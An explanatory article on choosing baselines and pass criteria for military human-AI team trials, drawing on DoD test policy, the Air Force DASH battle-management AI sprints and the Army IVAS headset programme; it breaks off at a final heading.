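# Choosing the Comparison Baseline and Pass Criterion for Human-AI Team Trials in the Military

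## What a human-AI team trial compares, and what counts as passing

In a human-AI team trial, people carry out a task with help from an AI system, and testers score how well they do. Armed forces hold these trials to decide whether an AI aid is worth buying and issuing to units. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, part of a US study of AI in military operations, defines a team broadly enough to include one person and one AI system, if they have to coordinate to complete the task.

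That study's committee doubted the common assumption that such a team will do better than the person or the AI system working alone. It judged that the team would do better only if the people can understand and predict what the AI system does, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output and take control in time. This is expert opinion, not a measurement, but it is a good reason to measure whether the team does better.

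To interpret a trial score, testers need a comparator, which is whatever they measure the crew's result against, and a pass criterion, which is the rule they set beforehand for deciding whether the result passes. Two officials can accept every number in a trial and still disagree about whether the aid passed if they have different comparators or pass criteria in mind.

### One task, four scores

Suppose an operator watches video from a surveillance drone and logs each vehicle that appears. The software under test draws a box around anything it rates as a likely vehicle. The operator can accept a box, ignore it, or log a vehicle that has no box. The testers use recorded footage and know where every vehicle is, so they can score four things. The figures below are invented, including the total of 200 vehicles in the footage.

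| What the testers score | How the search works | Vehicles found |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided operator | The same kind of operator searches without the boxes | 140 (70%) |
| Legacy-equipped crew | A crew uses the equipment and procedures now in service, here an older program that highlights movement | 156 (78%) |
| Algorithm alone | Testers count the boxes as they stand, and no human accepts or rejects any | 168 (84%) |
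| Aided crew | The operator works with the boxes | 164 (82%) |

The aided crew is what the trial is about. The other rows are the possible comparators.

The number of vehicles found is only half of the score, since a searcher who logs every rock and shed will miss very few vehicles. The US Department of Defense's manual on testing AI-enabled systems (DoD, 2024) pairs two measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of the real vehicles that the searcher finds, which is the figure in the table. Precision is the share of the logged items that really are vehicles. Suppose the software drew 280 boxes to get its 168 vehicles, and the aided crew logged 182 items to get its 164. The algorithm alone then has a precision of 60 percent and the aided crew 90 percent, so the algorithm is slightly ahead on recall but far behind on precision. Most detection software also has a sensitivity setting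 that trades recall against precision, so the algorithm alone has no single score until somebody fixes that setting. Testers therefore have to choose the measure as well as the comparator.

### What each comparison can settle

Comparing the aided crew with the unaided operator shows whether the aid helps a person. Both conditions use the same operator, footage and time limit and differ only in whether the boxes are shown, so the testers can attribute the 24 extra vehicles to the boxes. Researchers call this kind of gain augmentation. Designers want this comparison, but buyers learn less from it, because an aid can help a person and still be no better than what the unit already owns.

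To decide whether the new aid should replace or supplement the equipment in service, a buyer needs to compare a crew using the aid with a crew using the legacy equipment. In the example, this comparison reduces the gain from 24 vehicles to 8. The new aid may also come with a new screen, new procedures and a new training course, so if the crew does better, evaluators can't tell from the score which of these changes caused the improvement. That may not matter to a unit that will receive the whole package.

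Comparing the aided crew with the algorithm alone shows whether the person adds anything. Here the operator greatly improved precision but lowered recall, rejecting more correct boxes than he or she added for vehicles the software had missed. Researchers call it complementarity, or sometimes synergy, when a crew beats both the unaided operator and the algorithm alone. Whether a crew achieves this depends largely on whether operators accept the right boxes. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the software's reliability, among the things to test early, while design changes are still cheap.

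The algorithm's own score is easy to inflate. If the trial footage is too similar to the developer's training footage, the software will do better in the trial than over unfamiliar ground. DoD's manual for AI-enabled systems therefore requires an independent test set that shares no items with the training data and that testers withhold from the developer. Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to the mission; analysts at CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, caution that technical measures of a system may not track its operational performance.

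DoD's manual requires operational testers to evaluate how the AI model interacts with the human-machine team and the rest of the system, but lets them choose whether to test the model on its own. They must also examine response time, workload, and whether users notice and react when the software behaves unexpectedly. The manual covers a vehicle detector that learned from labelled pictures, but excludes generative AI, such as an aid that writes a summary of the video, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature.

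### What an "unaided" operator already has

Hardly any military operator works without tools. Someone searching drone video can typically pause, replay and zoom, lay a map beside the picture and ask a colleague for a second opinion. "Unaided" should therefore mean only that the AI aid under test is missing. Two test teams can both follow that definition and still run quite different trials. One turns off the boxes the AI draws on the video and leaves the rest of the workstation alone, while the other gives the operator a plain video player, perhaps because its laboratory has no real workstation. I would not be surprised if the same software showed a larger apparent gain against the plain player, so a claimed gain over unaided operators is hard to interpret without a list of what those operators had available.

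Sometimes the unaided operator and the legacy-equipped crew are the same baseline. If a unit has no detection software and puts one operator on each video feed, switching off the detection boxes reproduces how the unit works today, so one set of runs can serve for both comparisons.

They differ when the unit already has something that does part of the job. In the example, the older program that highlights movement accounts for the increase from 140 vehicles to 156. The gap could be wider if the unit now puts two people on each feed and plans to cut that to one when it adopts the new aid. No one in the force would then be working alone without software, so outperforming such an operator would show little about the effect of the planned change.

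The gap is also likely to grow with time, because the first AI aid to enter service becomes the legacy equipment for the next one. DoD's (2024) instruction on operational testing calls for adjusting follow-on tests more often for systems that evolve quickly, and gives AI-enabled systems as an example. An upgrade to such a system could easily beat the unaided operator and still be worse than the version it replaces. Operators who have relied on an aid for years may also have lost some of their skill at searching without it. A low unaided score would then reflect lost practice as well as the value of the aid.

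### Uncertainty and the pass rule

The aided crew in the example found 82 percent of the vehicles, and the legacy-equipped crew found 78 percent. Footage from another day, or other operators, would have given somewhat different figures. Testers allow for this variation with a confidence interval, which is a range around the measured result. If they repeated the trial many times and calculated a 95 percent confidence interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true value.

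Treating every vehicle as an independent try gives an interval from about 4 points worse to about 12 points better for the gain of 4 percentage points over the legacy-equipped crew. With 800 vehicles for each crew and the same percentages, the interval would run from just above zero to about 8 points better. Real intervals are often wider because one operator's searches are not independent of each other. Ten operators who each look for 80 vehicles provide less information about operators in general than a larger group would.

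The pass criterion determines how testers use that range. Four kinds of criterion are relevant here, and their formal versions add rules about error rates and sample size.

- **Superiority test.** The aid passes only if the data show that the aided crew does better than the comparator. The trial with 200 vehicles fails, since its interval includes zero and losses; the one with 800 just passes.
- **Non-inferiority test.** The aid passes if the data rule out the aided crew being worse than the comparator by more than a margin, the largest loss the testers agreed in advance to accept. With a margin of 5 points, the trial with 200 vehicles passes.
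- **Equivalence test.** The aid passes if the data rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction. The trial with 200 vehicles fails at 5 points, because a gain of 12 is still possible.
- **Fixed requirement.** The system must reach a set score whatever any comparator achieves.

So the same 200 vehicles, crews and scores give a fail under one rule and a pass under another. A failed superiority test does not show that the aid is useless, because the trial may have been too small to detect a benefit.

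A pass rule based on a fixed requirement also has to specify whether the measured score or the lower end of its interval must reach the requirement. If the requirement is 80 percent, the aided crew's score of 82 percent clears it, but the interval runs from roughly 77 to 87 percent, so the lower end does not. Fixed requirements are well established in US testing. DoD expects programme managers to leave enough money and time to compare a system's effectiveness with its technical and operational requirements.

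An interval accounts only for chance in the sample, so it is reliable only if the sample resembles the conditions in which crews will use the aid. DoD's guidebook warns that some AI models react strongly to small changes in input and that their configuration often changes quickly, both of which make it harder to generalise from a particular test. For example, a narrow interval from desert footage may be a poor guide to performance in a snow-covered forest.

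### Who sets the criterion and who uses the result

In the United States the work starts in the programme office, which manages the development and purchase of the aid. Under DoD's instruction, the programme manager sets up a working group with testers, users, the people who write the requirements, and specialists in fields such as statistics and human behaviour. The group checks that the requirements are measurable and testable. It then agrees with the programme manager on the focus, scope and resources of the testing, and they record this in a test and evaluation master plan or a similar document. A separate DoD manual (2024) governs what goes into that plan for operational testing. The requirements and this plan are the natural places to fix the comparator and the pass criterion before the trial.

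The service's own test agency, such as the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, plans and runs the operational test. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, describes this test as an evaluation of a system's effectiveness and suitability in realistic conditions, before full-rate production or deployment. The agency has to use trained operators. DoD lets the contractor's staff take part only as much as they would in real operations, which keeps the developer's engineers from raising the aided crew's score.

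The Pentagon's operational test office, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, sits above the services and keeps a list of programmes it oversees. Operational testing of a listed programme may not begin until the office has approved the test plan. The office also analyses the data independently of the service's test agency and reports to the Secretary of Defense, the congressional defense committees and the official who makes the decision.

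That official is the milestone decision authority. Under the Air Force policy directive *DAFPD 20-1*, this person can approve a programme's entry into its next phase and is accountable for the programme's cost, schedule and performance. The test result informs that decision but does not determine it. Even the strictest check in DoD's instruction only requires the Pentagon's test office to submit its report on the initial operational test, favourable or not, before a major programme goes beyond low-rate initial production.

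Changes to these arrangements are giving the services more of the choice. In July 2026 the Air Force put all 17 of its acquisition portfolios under portfolio acquisition executives, and its *PEO to PAE Delegation* (2026) passed decision authority to them. Meanwhile, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts after a May 2025 order had reduced the Pentagon test office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes then on its list. Scanlon's *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. For the others, the programme and its service can settle the comparator and the criterion without the test office's approval.

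Outsiders will also find it harder to learn what they chose. By August 2026, the office had removed all of its public reports from its website and two members of Congress were demanding an explanation, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

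## The case for requiring the aided crew to beat the unaided operator

The simplest pass rule for an AI aid is that operators must do better with it than without it. The rule's main advantage, as in the drone example, is that only the aid changes between the two conditions, so testers can attribute the gain to it.

Using the same operators in both conditions also makes the results of a small trial more precise. Operators vary in skill, and if testers give the aid to one group and withhold it from another, one group may happen to get the better searchers. Suppose ten operators find 82 percent of the vehicles in drone footage with an aid, ten others find 70 percent without it, and scores within each group have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 12-point gain then runs from about 2 points worse to 26 points better. If the same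 ten operators search both ways, testers can analyze each person's improvement. If those improvements have a standard deviation of 6 points, the interval narrows to about 8 to 16 points better.

The comparison is also cheap. Testers need no legacy equipment, only a way to turn the aid off, so they can repeat the trial each time the developer changes the software. It is a sensible early screen, because an aid that doesn't help a crew beat the unaided operator probably doesn't deserve a costly operational test. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded an Air Force battle laboratory in Nevada, argued in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that a new capability "has got to be measured against something" before anyone can know objectively that it helps.

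### What the DASH experiments set out to measure

Finney's laboratory, the Shadow Operations Center at Nellis Air Force Base, hosts a series of experiments built around this comparison, called the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each sprint, software teams from several companies and one from the laboratory spend about two weeks building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The organisers use a model that divides command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each sprint covers a small part of it. This narrow focus makes it easier to trace a gain to a particular tool.

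A week-long forerunner in September 2024 already had the right aim: Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team in charge, wanted to compare decisions against baseline problems and measure the change in the human-machine team's performance (Henley, *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation*, written for Air Force public affairs). At the end of the week, Cannon said the results had "certainly exceeded human ability" but conceded that the data were not yet good enough for final assertions.

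In the official notice for DASH 1, the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025), the organisers asked how many chances to decide went unnoticed, how quickly and accurately the human-machine team decided, and how confident the operator was in the team's solution. Notices for the DASH 2 and DASH 3 tasks on the procurement site BidNet Direct repeated those questions. Answering them requires scores for the aided crew, but most of the figures the Air Force later published describe the software alone.

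### DASH 1: faster teams, and three figures for the software

The first sprint, in April 2025, dealt with a decision the Air Force calls "perceive actionable entity". A battle manager looks at something on the battlefield, such as an enemy launcher or a downed pilot, and works out which actions towards it are possible, permitted and desirable. Four companies and the laboratory's own coders built tools for American and Canadian battle managers.

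*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes a trial with the two arms this pass rule needs. Battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with only their existing tools and training, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the prototypes. The assessment team compared speed and accuracy between the two arms.

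Cannon gave four results from the initial analysis:

- The human-machine team's average decision time fell sevenfold.
- The software responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as the humans alone.
- The software generated three times as many valid solutions.
- The software's errors were "on par with human error".

Only the cut in decision time describes the aided crew. In the other three comparisons, Cannon compared the algorithm alone with unaided operators. Henley nevertheless quoted him as saying that the experiment showed how machine support can improve decision quality. That may be true, but the article gave no error rate for the aided crew. The published error figure would be the same whether the crew caught most of the software's mistakes or approved many of them in haste.

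Much of the threefold rise in valid solutions came from covering more dilemmas. The software responded to more than twice as many, so it produced less than one and a half times as many valid solutions per dilemma. The wider coverage could be very useful to a crew that would otherwise miss those dilemmas, as long as the crew has time to act on the extra answers.

More answers at the same error rate also mean more wrong answers. Suppose that one in five is wrong for humans and software alike. Humans who give 10 answers produce 8 valid ones and 2 errors, while software that gives 30 produces 24 valid ones and 6 errors. The software has tripled the valid solutions and its error rate is "on par", but the crew now has three times as many bad answers to weed out. (The phrase "on par" carries little weight anyway without a sample size and a margin fixed in advance.)

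### DASH 2: thousands of options, some of them unusable

The second sprint, in July 2025, covered "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Six companies and the laboratory's team took part. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that the final demonstrations compared human-only with human-machine performance on speed, quantity and quality. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also described human-only teams competing against human-machine teams.

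The published results again leave out the aided crew. The machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. Their accuracy was on par with that of humans, but Henley reported a gain in accuracy in the headline and followed the machines' scores with a colonel's statement that human-machine teaming was "no longer theoretical".

Even the size of the software's speed advantage is unclear. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on that team, said the tools produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Claude's numbers make the software 120 times faster at producing a set of options and 400 times faster per option. Breaking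 Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives the second figure. The officers' accounts also differ on the number of options. Ohlund said the software produced thirty times as many as the humans, but Claude's numbers imply only about three times as many. The two officers may have had different tools or tasks in mind.

None of these ratios measures how much faster the aided crew decides, because timing stops before anyone has read the options. Suppose the ten options arrive after eight seconds and the crew spends four minutes checking them. The crew would then take a little over four minutes instead of 16, which is roughly a fourfold improvement rather than a 120-fold one. That would still be a large benefit, and it is the one a buyer would get. The closest evidence to a team result is one participant's recollection. Senior Airman Besner Carranza told DefenseScoop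 that the whole process took about 10 minutes in the baseline run and was much faster with the tools.

Checking matters because some of the options would not have worked. Claude said they "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* also reported, was a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a target under cloud. An operator can't dismiss such a proposal at a glance, since the weapon may suit the target in clear weather. Claude blamed the two-week build, which left no time for all the checks and balances, and expected that humans would have to confirm the options for the foreseeable future. Accuracy could still have been on par, as claimed, because the human planners may have made as many mistakes.

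The volume of output makes checking even harder. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, which is about 300 options per problem and three minutes to review them. Ohlund said of one tool, possibly one of these two, that fixing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90. At 70 percent, 90 of every 300 options would be unusable, and at 90 percent, 30 still would be. Nobody can read 300 options in three minutes, so the crew has to rely on the tool's ranking and look only at the top few. Testers should therefore score whether those few are valid and whether the crew picks a good one, because an error rate for the whole list is a poor measure of either.

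### DASH 3: the best tool against the human average

In the third DASH sprint, in September 2025, seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on complete courses of action, which set out the main attack or other task and the supporting aircraft, refuelling, jamming and timing it needs. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best machine's plans were "viable and tactically valid", while humans typically took around 19 minutes and only 48 percent of their options met that standard.

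Those percentages compare one algorithm working alone with the unaided operators as a group. The operators also used the tools, and First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that made a good starting point. That suggests the crews finished or corrected plans by hand, which takes time and could make the plans better or worse. Henley gave no validity score or planning time for crews working with the tools. Ohlund still presented the comparison as evidence that AI could improve the speed and accuracy of decision-making while humans kept the final say.

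Comparing the best of several tools with the human average also biases the result in the tool's favor, because the top score reflects luck as well as quality. If seven equally good tools each have an 80 percent chance of producing a valid plan, and each attempts 20 plans, the top score will average about 91 percent. This effect could explain only part of a 49-point gap. The bias shrinks as the number of plans grows, but the published account doesn't say how many plans the 97 percent is based on.

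The best tool's score matters because the Air Force would presumably buy that tool rather than the average one. Testers can choose the best tool on one set of scenarios and then score it on a fresh set, so that lucky results in the first set don't inflate its score. They should also report the spread among human crews. If 80 percent of the best crew's plans were valid, the Air Force would have grounds to study how that crew worked before concluding that people cannot do the job.

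### The 2026 events: the right runs, but no scores

In May 2026 the organisers ran a larger event called MASH, in which each simulation chained three tools built by different teams. One tool recommended actions, another matched weapons to them, and a third built the courses of action. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was still under way and that early trends showed a significant acceleration in decision-making, but he gave no figures (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). Even complete team scores would measure only the chain as a whole, so testers would have to swap one tool at a time to learn which of them helped.

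In the next DASH, in July 2026, a Space Force member led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. Henley reported in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software from the Air Force Research Laboratory scored both baseline runs and runs with the vendors' tools in real time, and showed the results to operators and vendors. Researchers also analysed operators' workload, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's lead for the event, said it demonstrated that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental resources. But Henley published no times, error rates or workload scores for either kind of run.

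The Air Force seems to have already collected much of the data needed to apply this pass rule. Its human-factors research unit, the 711th Human Performance Wing, gathered data on operator performance and workload in DASH 2. Publishing the aided crew's times and error rates beside the unaided ones would do more to settle whether the tools help than another record set by the software.

### Whether the human group was a fair comparator

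A low score for unaided operators makes almost any aid look good, so it matters who they were and what they had to work with. Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers of DASH 3 had deliberately taken operators outside their normal training. The tasks ranged from standard ones, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, to obscure ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel that was adrift. Most participants knew air operations best, and one enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience with electronic warfare.

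The operators also worked without their usual systems and data. The real networks and performance figures are classified, and certifying new software for those networks could take months, so the experiment used unclassified approximations. Operators and software started from the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included spreadsheets of weapon statistics. The operators then had an hour to solve the problems and were deliberately put under pressure. Unlike the best software tools, they often forgot or misremembered what they had read.

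The organisers had reasons for each of these choices. They want to connect forces across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace, and familiar air tasks would not have tested that. Using unclassified data let six companies and two allies take part. Ohlund regarded stress as part of a realistic operating environment. He also told SIGNAL Media that the organisers rotated operators and mixed junior with senior people. The lack of training may be realistic too. A staff sergeant at DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he was not trained to make full use of other services' systems if a future conflict required it.

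These conditions most distort comparisons between humans and a machine, because stress and forgetting lower the human score but not the software's. The software's developers could also prepare in a way the operators could not. The company behind the 97 percent result had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative documents into a form its tool could use. A cleaned, searchable briefing might have helped the human planners too, and giving them one would show how much of the tool's lead came from this preparation.

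Stress and unfamiliar data distort the comparison less when the same crew is tested with and without the aid, because the crew faces them both times. The measured gain is real for that crew, but a better-trained crew might gain much less. Suppose an untrained crew produces 48 percent valid plans alone and 90 percent with a tool, a gain of 42 points. After a course on other services' weapons, the same crew might reach 75 percent alone and 92 percent with the tool. The tool then adds 17 points, and the course alone adds 27. A force that tests only untrained crews can't see that it could have trained people instead of buying software, or done some of both.

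Testers can deal with this without giving up hard scenarios. They can report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar tasks and for junior and senior operators, and train at least some crews on the unfamiliar systems before the baseline run. Despite the headline numbers, Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use, and he did not see them as standalone replacements for human planners. In the organisers' model, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

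### Practice and order effects

One drawback of testing the same people twice is that they change between the runs. At MASH, Captain Adam Sochia said that a single task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The tool may account for most of the improvement, but his team had also spent a week on this kind of problem, in a sprint where developers sat behind the operators and kept improving the software.

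DASH 1 had the same weakness. The U.S. Air Force notice scheduled the initial scenario run for 31 March and the final runs with software for 8 to 10 April, with an optional run in between. By the last days the battle managers would have known the simulator, the rules and the style of problem much better than at the start. The sevenfold cut in decision time therefore combines the effects of the tools and of practice, which cannot be separated using the published results. Practice alone is unlikely to make an experienced crew seven times faster, but it could account for a good part of the change. Order can also bias a trial the other way, for instance if crews are tired by the time they get the aid.

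The usual solution is to have half of the crews start without the tool and half start with it. In the invented example below, an unpractised crew without the tool needs 20 minutes per decision. The tool saves 4 minutes, and the practice gained in a first run saves 6 minutes in the second.

| Crews | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Start without the tool | Unaided, 20 minutes | Aided, 10 minutes |
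| Start with the tool | Aided, 16 minutes | Unaided, 14 minutes |

If every crew follows the top row, decision time appears to halve, and the testers credit the tool with saving 10 minutes when it saved only 4. With both rows, the unaided runs average 17 minutes and the aided runs 13. The 4-minute difference is the tool's true effect, because practice has helped both conditions equally.

Crews could remember their answers if they repeated a scenario, so DASH 1 used similar but not identical ones. But if the scenario used with the tool is easier, testers may mistake its effect for a benefit of the tool. Testers can first check on other unaided crews that the two scenarios are equally hard. They can also vary the assignment so that each scenario appears equally often with and without the tool, and equally often in the first and second runs. With two scenarios and two conditions, this takes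 four groups of crews.

Alternating works less well when users learn something lasting from the tool. Several battle managers at DASH 2 said the experience had made them more aware of options outside the Air Force. A crew that has just seen a tool suggest a Navy destroyer may think of one unprompted in its next unaided run, which would make the tool's benefit look smaller than it is. Testers can check for this by comparing only the first runs, 20 minutes against 16 in the example. This takes more crews because it no longer compares each crew with itself.

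A sprint also has a practical obstacle, because there is no tool to test on the first day. The organisers also needed an unaided run at the start so that developers could watch how crews make decisions. They could keep that run as unscored familiarisation. In the last few days they would freeze the software, move the developers away from the operators and hold new runs with and without the tool in alternating order. At DASH 2 a simulation took 45 minutes, so a crew could complete two runs with the tool and two without in three hours.

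## The case for requiring the aided crew to beat the equipment in service

Testing the same crew with and without a tool shows whether the tool helps, but a fielding decision also depends on what the unit gives up to get it. A soldier can wear only one headset and an operator can watch only so many screens, so a new aid usually displaces something. Even an aid that is added to the old equipment takes up money, weight and training time. The fair comparison is therefore with a crew using the equipment it would keep if the programme were cancelled.

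Night-vision equipment shows why an unaided operator can be a poor baseline. If testers compare a new headset switched on with the same headset switched off, the soldier in the second condition is in the dark, and almost any headset would do better. Infantry units already own night-vision goggles, so nobody fights that way. The comparison also misses the headset's physical burdens, because the soldier carries its weight and looks around its frame in both conditions. A comparison with a crew using the old goggles would include these burdens, along with flat batteries, slow start-up and any time the unit loses learning the new controls.

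### The Pentagon test office's guidance on baselines

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) once published guidance on this kind of trial, *Baseline Evaluation*, which starts from the aim of defence acquisition, including "measurable improvements to mission capability". One way to measure an improvement, according to the guidance, is to compare how well a unit accomplishes its mission with the new system and with the legacy system. The office wanted this comparison in addition to a check on whether the new system has its required performance characteristics.

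The measure is the unit's success in its mission, which better-performing equipment may not improve. A better sensor may detect vehicles farther away and still not help a company that can't pass the sightings on in time.

Missions are also hard to compare, because much in a field exercise is outside the testers' control, especially when two forces manoeuvre against each other. DOT&E therefore advised testers to keep five things as similar as possible between trials:

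- the mission
- the size, organisation and capability of the enemy force
- the terrain or other environment
- the size, organisation and capability of the friendly force
- the time available

The guidance offers several initial operational tests as models. For the Stryker, a wheeled armoured vehicle, the Army ran a side-by-side test in which one unit had Strykers and another had the legacy system. In this design, both units can face the same kind of enemy. For the M2A3 Bradley, a tracked infantry vehicle, a unit with the new version fought a unit with the older M2A1. Winning such a head-to-head fight shows only that a unit can beat an opponent with American equipment. The Army had also fielded an M2A2 in between, so a win over the M2A1 would leave open whether the M2A3 was better than the best Bradley already in service.

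The guidance gives a result only for the Apache Block III attack helicopter. A team with the older Block 2 Apache could not complete a mission in high, hot and windy conditions, while a team with the Block III completed it with power to spare. This comparison convincingly demonstrates better flight performance, and it conveys the value of that improvement to a commander much better than a requirement for a certain amount of engine power would have. But both teams might have succeeded on a cool day near sea level, so a buyer also needs to know how often units will fly in high, hot and windy conditions.

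### The IVAS headset

The US Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) shows what this comparison can reveal about a large programme and how little the findings may change it. IVAS was a sensor and display system more than an AI aid. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, which the office rewrote for each annual report, describes a see-through display with thermal and low-light sensors, a compass and mapping software, plus a body-worn computer and a radio. The system could also show the view from the soldier's rifle sight. The Army wanted better communication, mobility, awareness and marksmanship in close combat, and planned to equip more than 100,000 soldiers. In November 2018 it gave Microsoft an agreement worth up to $22 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne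 Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026).

The Pentagon's acquisition office approved the purchase of IVAS headsets before the decisive test. In December 2020 it let the Army buy up to 10,000, on condition that the Army fix the problems found so far and verify the fixes before fielding. In April 2021 the Army compared soldiers wearing IVAS with soldiers using their current equipment in several events, but DOT&E reported the details only in a restricted edition of its report. The Army then postponed its main demonstration from September 2021 to summer 2022 to allow time for corrections.

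Shortly before that demonstration, the Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) reported that officials had never set a minimum level of user acceptance, one of the programme's core measures, although the Army had surveyed soldiers on whether they accepted the headset. Officials at Army Futures Command took user acceptance to mean "a Soldier doing their job better and quicker using IVAS". This definition seems to require improvement, but it doesn't specify what the soldier's performance should be compared with or how much better it has to be.

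The demonstration took place at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in mid-2022, under a plan that the test office had approved. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS 1.0 and one with its current equipment. Soldiers also fired on three live ranges: one for individuals in a fixed position, one for moving pairs and one for moving squads. They completed each range by day and by night, with IVAS and with their current equipment.

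In its 2022 article, DOT&E reported that the company was more successful in its missions with its current equipment than with IVAS. On the range for pairs, soldiers hit fewer targets with IVAS and engaged them more slowly. They also preferred their current equipment, which included two types of night-vision device and a system called Nett Warrior. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom with IVAS, such as headache, nausea, eyestrain or neck strain. Their complaints included poor vision in low light, a narrow field of view and difficulty telling friend from foe.

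The public account omits the hit rates, the engagement times and any measure of uncertainty, and it reports slower fire and fewer hits for only one range. The mission result rests on a single mission with the old equipment, so chance or the order of the missions could have affected it. Still, the mission result, the shooting and the soldiers' preferences all favoured the old equipment. IVAS had not shown superiority, but nobody outside the programme can tell whether it would have passed a non-inferiority test without knowing how much worse it performed.

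Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that, according to the restricted test report, leaders and soldiers credited the latest version of the headset with better navigation and coordination of unit movements. Nickolas Guertin, then head of the test office, thought the headset could be salvaged and recommended improvements before widespread deployment. A yes-or-no result for the whole mission would have hidden that the map and navigation functions were perhaps worth keeping even if the night-vision display was not.

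The Army changed its plans but kept buying headsets. It planned to field 5,000 IVAS 1.0 headsets with better reliability and 5,000 of version 1.1 with a better low-light sensor, and to develop a redesigned version 1.2 for full production. DOT&E's 2023 article reports software changes to versions 1.0 and 1.1 and hardware changes to version 1.1, with other deficiencies to be corrected in version 1.2. By 2024 the Army had no further operational tests planned for versions 1.0 and 1.1.

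The baseline also seems to have changed. Nextgov's *Army headset's latest version clears hurdle, but service wishlist remains long* (2023) reports that soldiers at Fort Drum, New York, tried version 1.2 in August 2023 and called it much improved over an earlier, heavier version. An Army spokesman said these reviews had led the service's acquisition chief to approve more development. But the earlier version had performed worse than the old goggles, so the new one could be much better and still perform worse than the goggles.

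A year later the Army held a user assessment with two infantry squads at Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington. According to DOT&E's 2024 article, the assessment was meant to find out whether the new shape worked better with soldiers' weapons, whether the sensors met their requirements and whether the network could support certain robots. The programme's own managers ran it. It wasn't an operational test, and its published aims did not include a comparison with current equipment.

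In April 2025 the Army approved the transfer of Microsoft's contract to Anduril, a defence technology company, and cancelled the next operational assessment, which was scheduled for that month. According to DOT&E's 2025 article, the Army no longer intended to test, produce or field any version of IVAS. By then the Army had nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) put the whole programme's estimated cost at $1.8 billion.

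This outcome had causes beyond the 2022 demonstration. In a statement to Nieberg (2026), in *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*, the Army said it did not field the first 10,000 headsets because of soldiers' feedback and unacceptable reliability, and that it made this decision only after buying them. It said version 1.2 had improved enough in low light and reliability but cost too much to produce at scale. An official from the inspector general's office told Congress that fast-moving requirements had pushed the programme into using immature technology.

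Congress's auditor, GAO, found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that version 1.2 did not adequately address earlier complaints, including poor performance in low light (quoted in Seck, 2026, *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals*). GAO also cited an Army evaluation in which the headsets performed no better than existing equipment, and noted that the programme never put version 1.1 through operational testing. The Army and GAO therefore disagree about whether version 1.2 fixed the low-light problem. A night mission comparing version 1.2 side by side with the current goggles would have tested this directly.

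The 2022 comparison was useful because it exposed the problem before the Army had equipped 100,000 soldiers. It saved less money than it could have because permission to buy 10,000 headsets had come 18 months earlier and the Army did not treat the result as a reason to stop. A pass rule limits spending only if the trial comes before the purchase and someone has agreed in advance to act on a failure.

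The same question will soon come up for a system with more AI in it. Anduril and Rivet are building prototypes for the successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command. Anduril promotes its version as a single system combining night vision, augmented reality and AI. Its Lattice software, which the company had planned to add to IVAS, uses computer vision to detect, track and classify objects near the user. Brigades will give feedback through continuous assessments, according to Seck. If those assessments compare each prototype only with the previous one, the Army could repeat the problem it had with version 1.2.

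### A fixed requirement as the alternative

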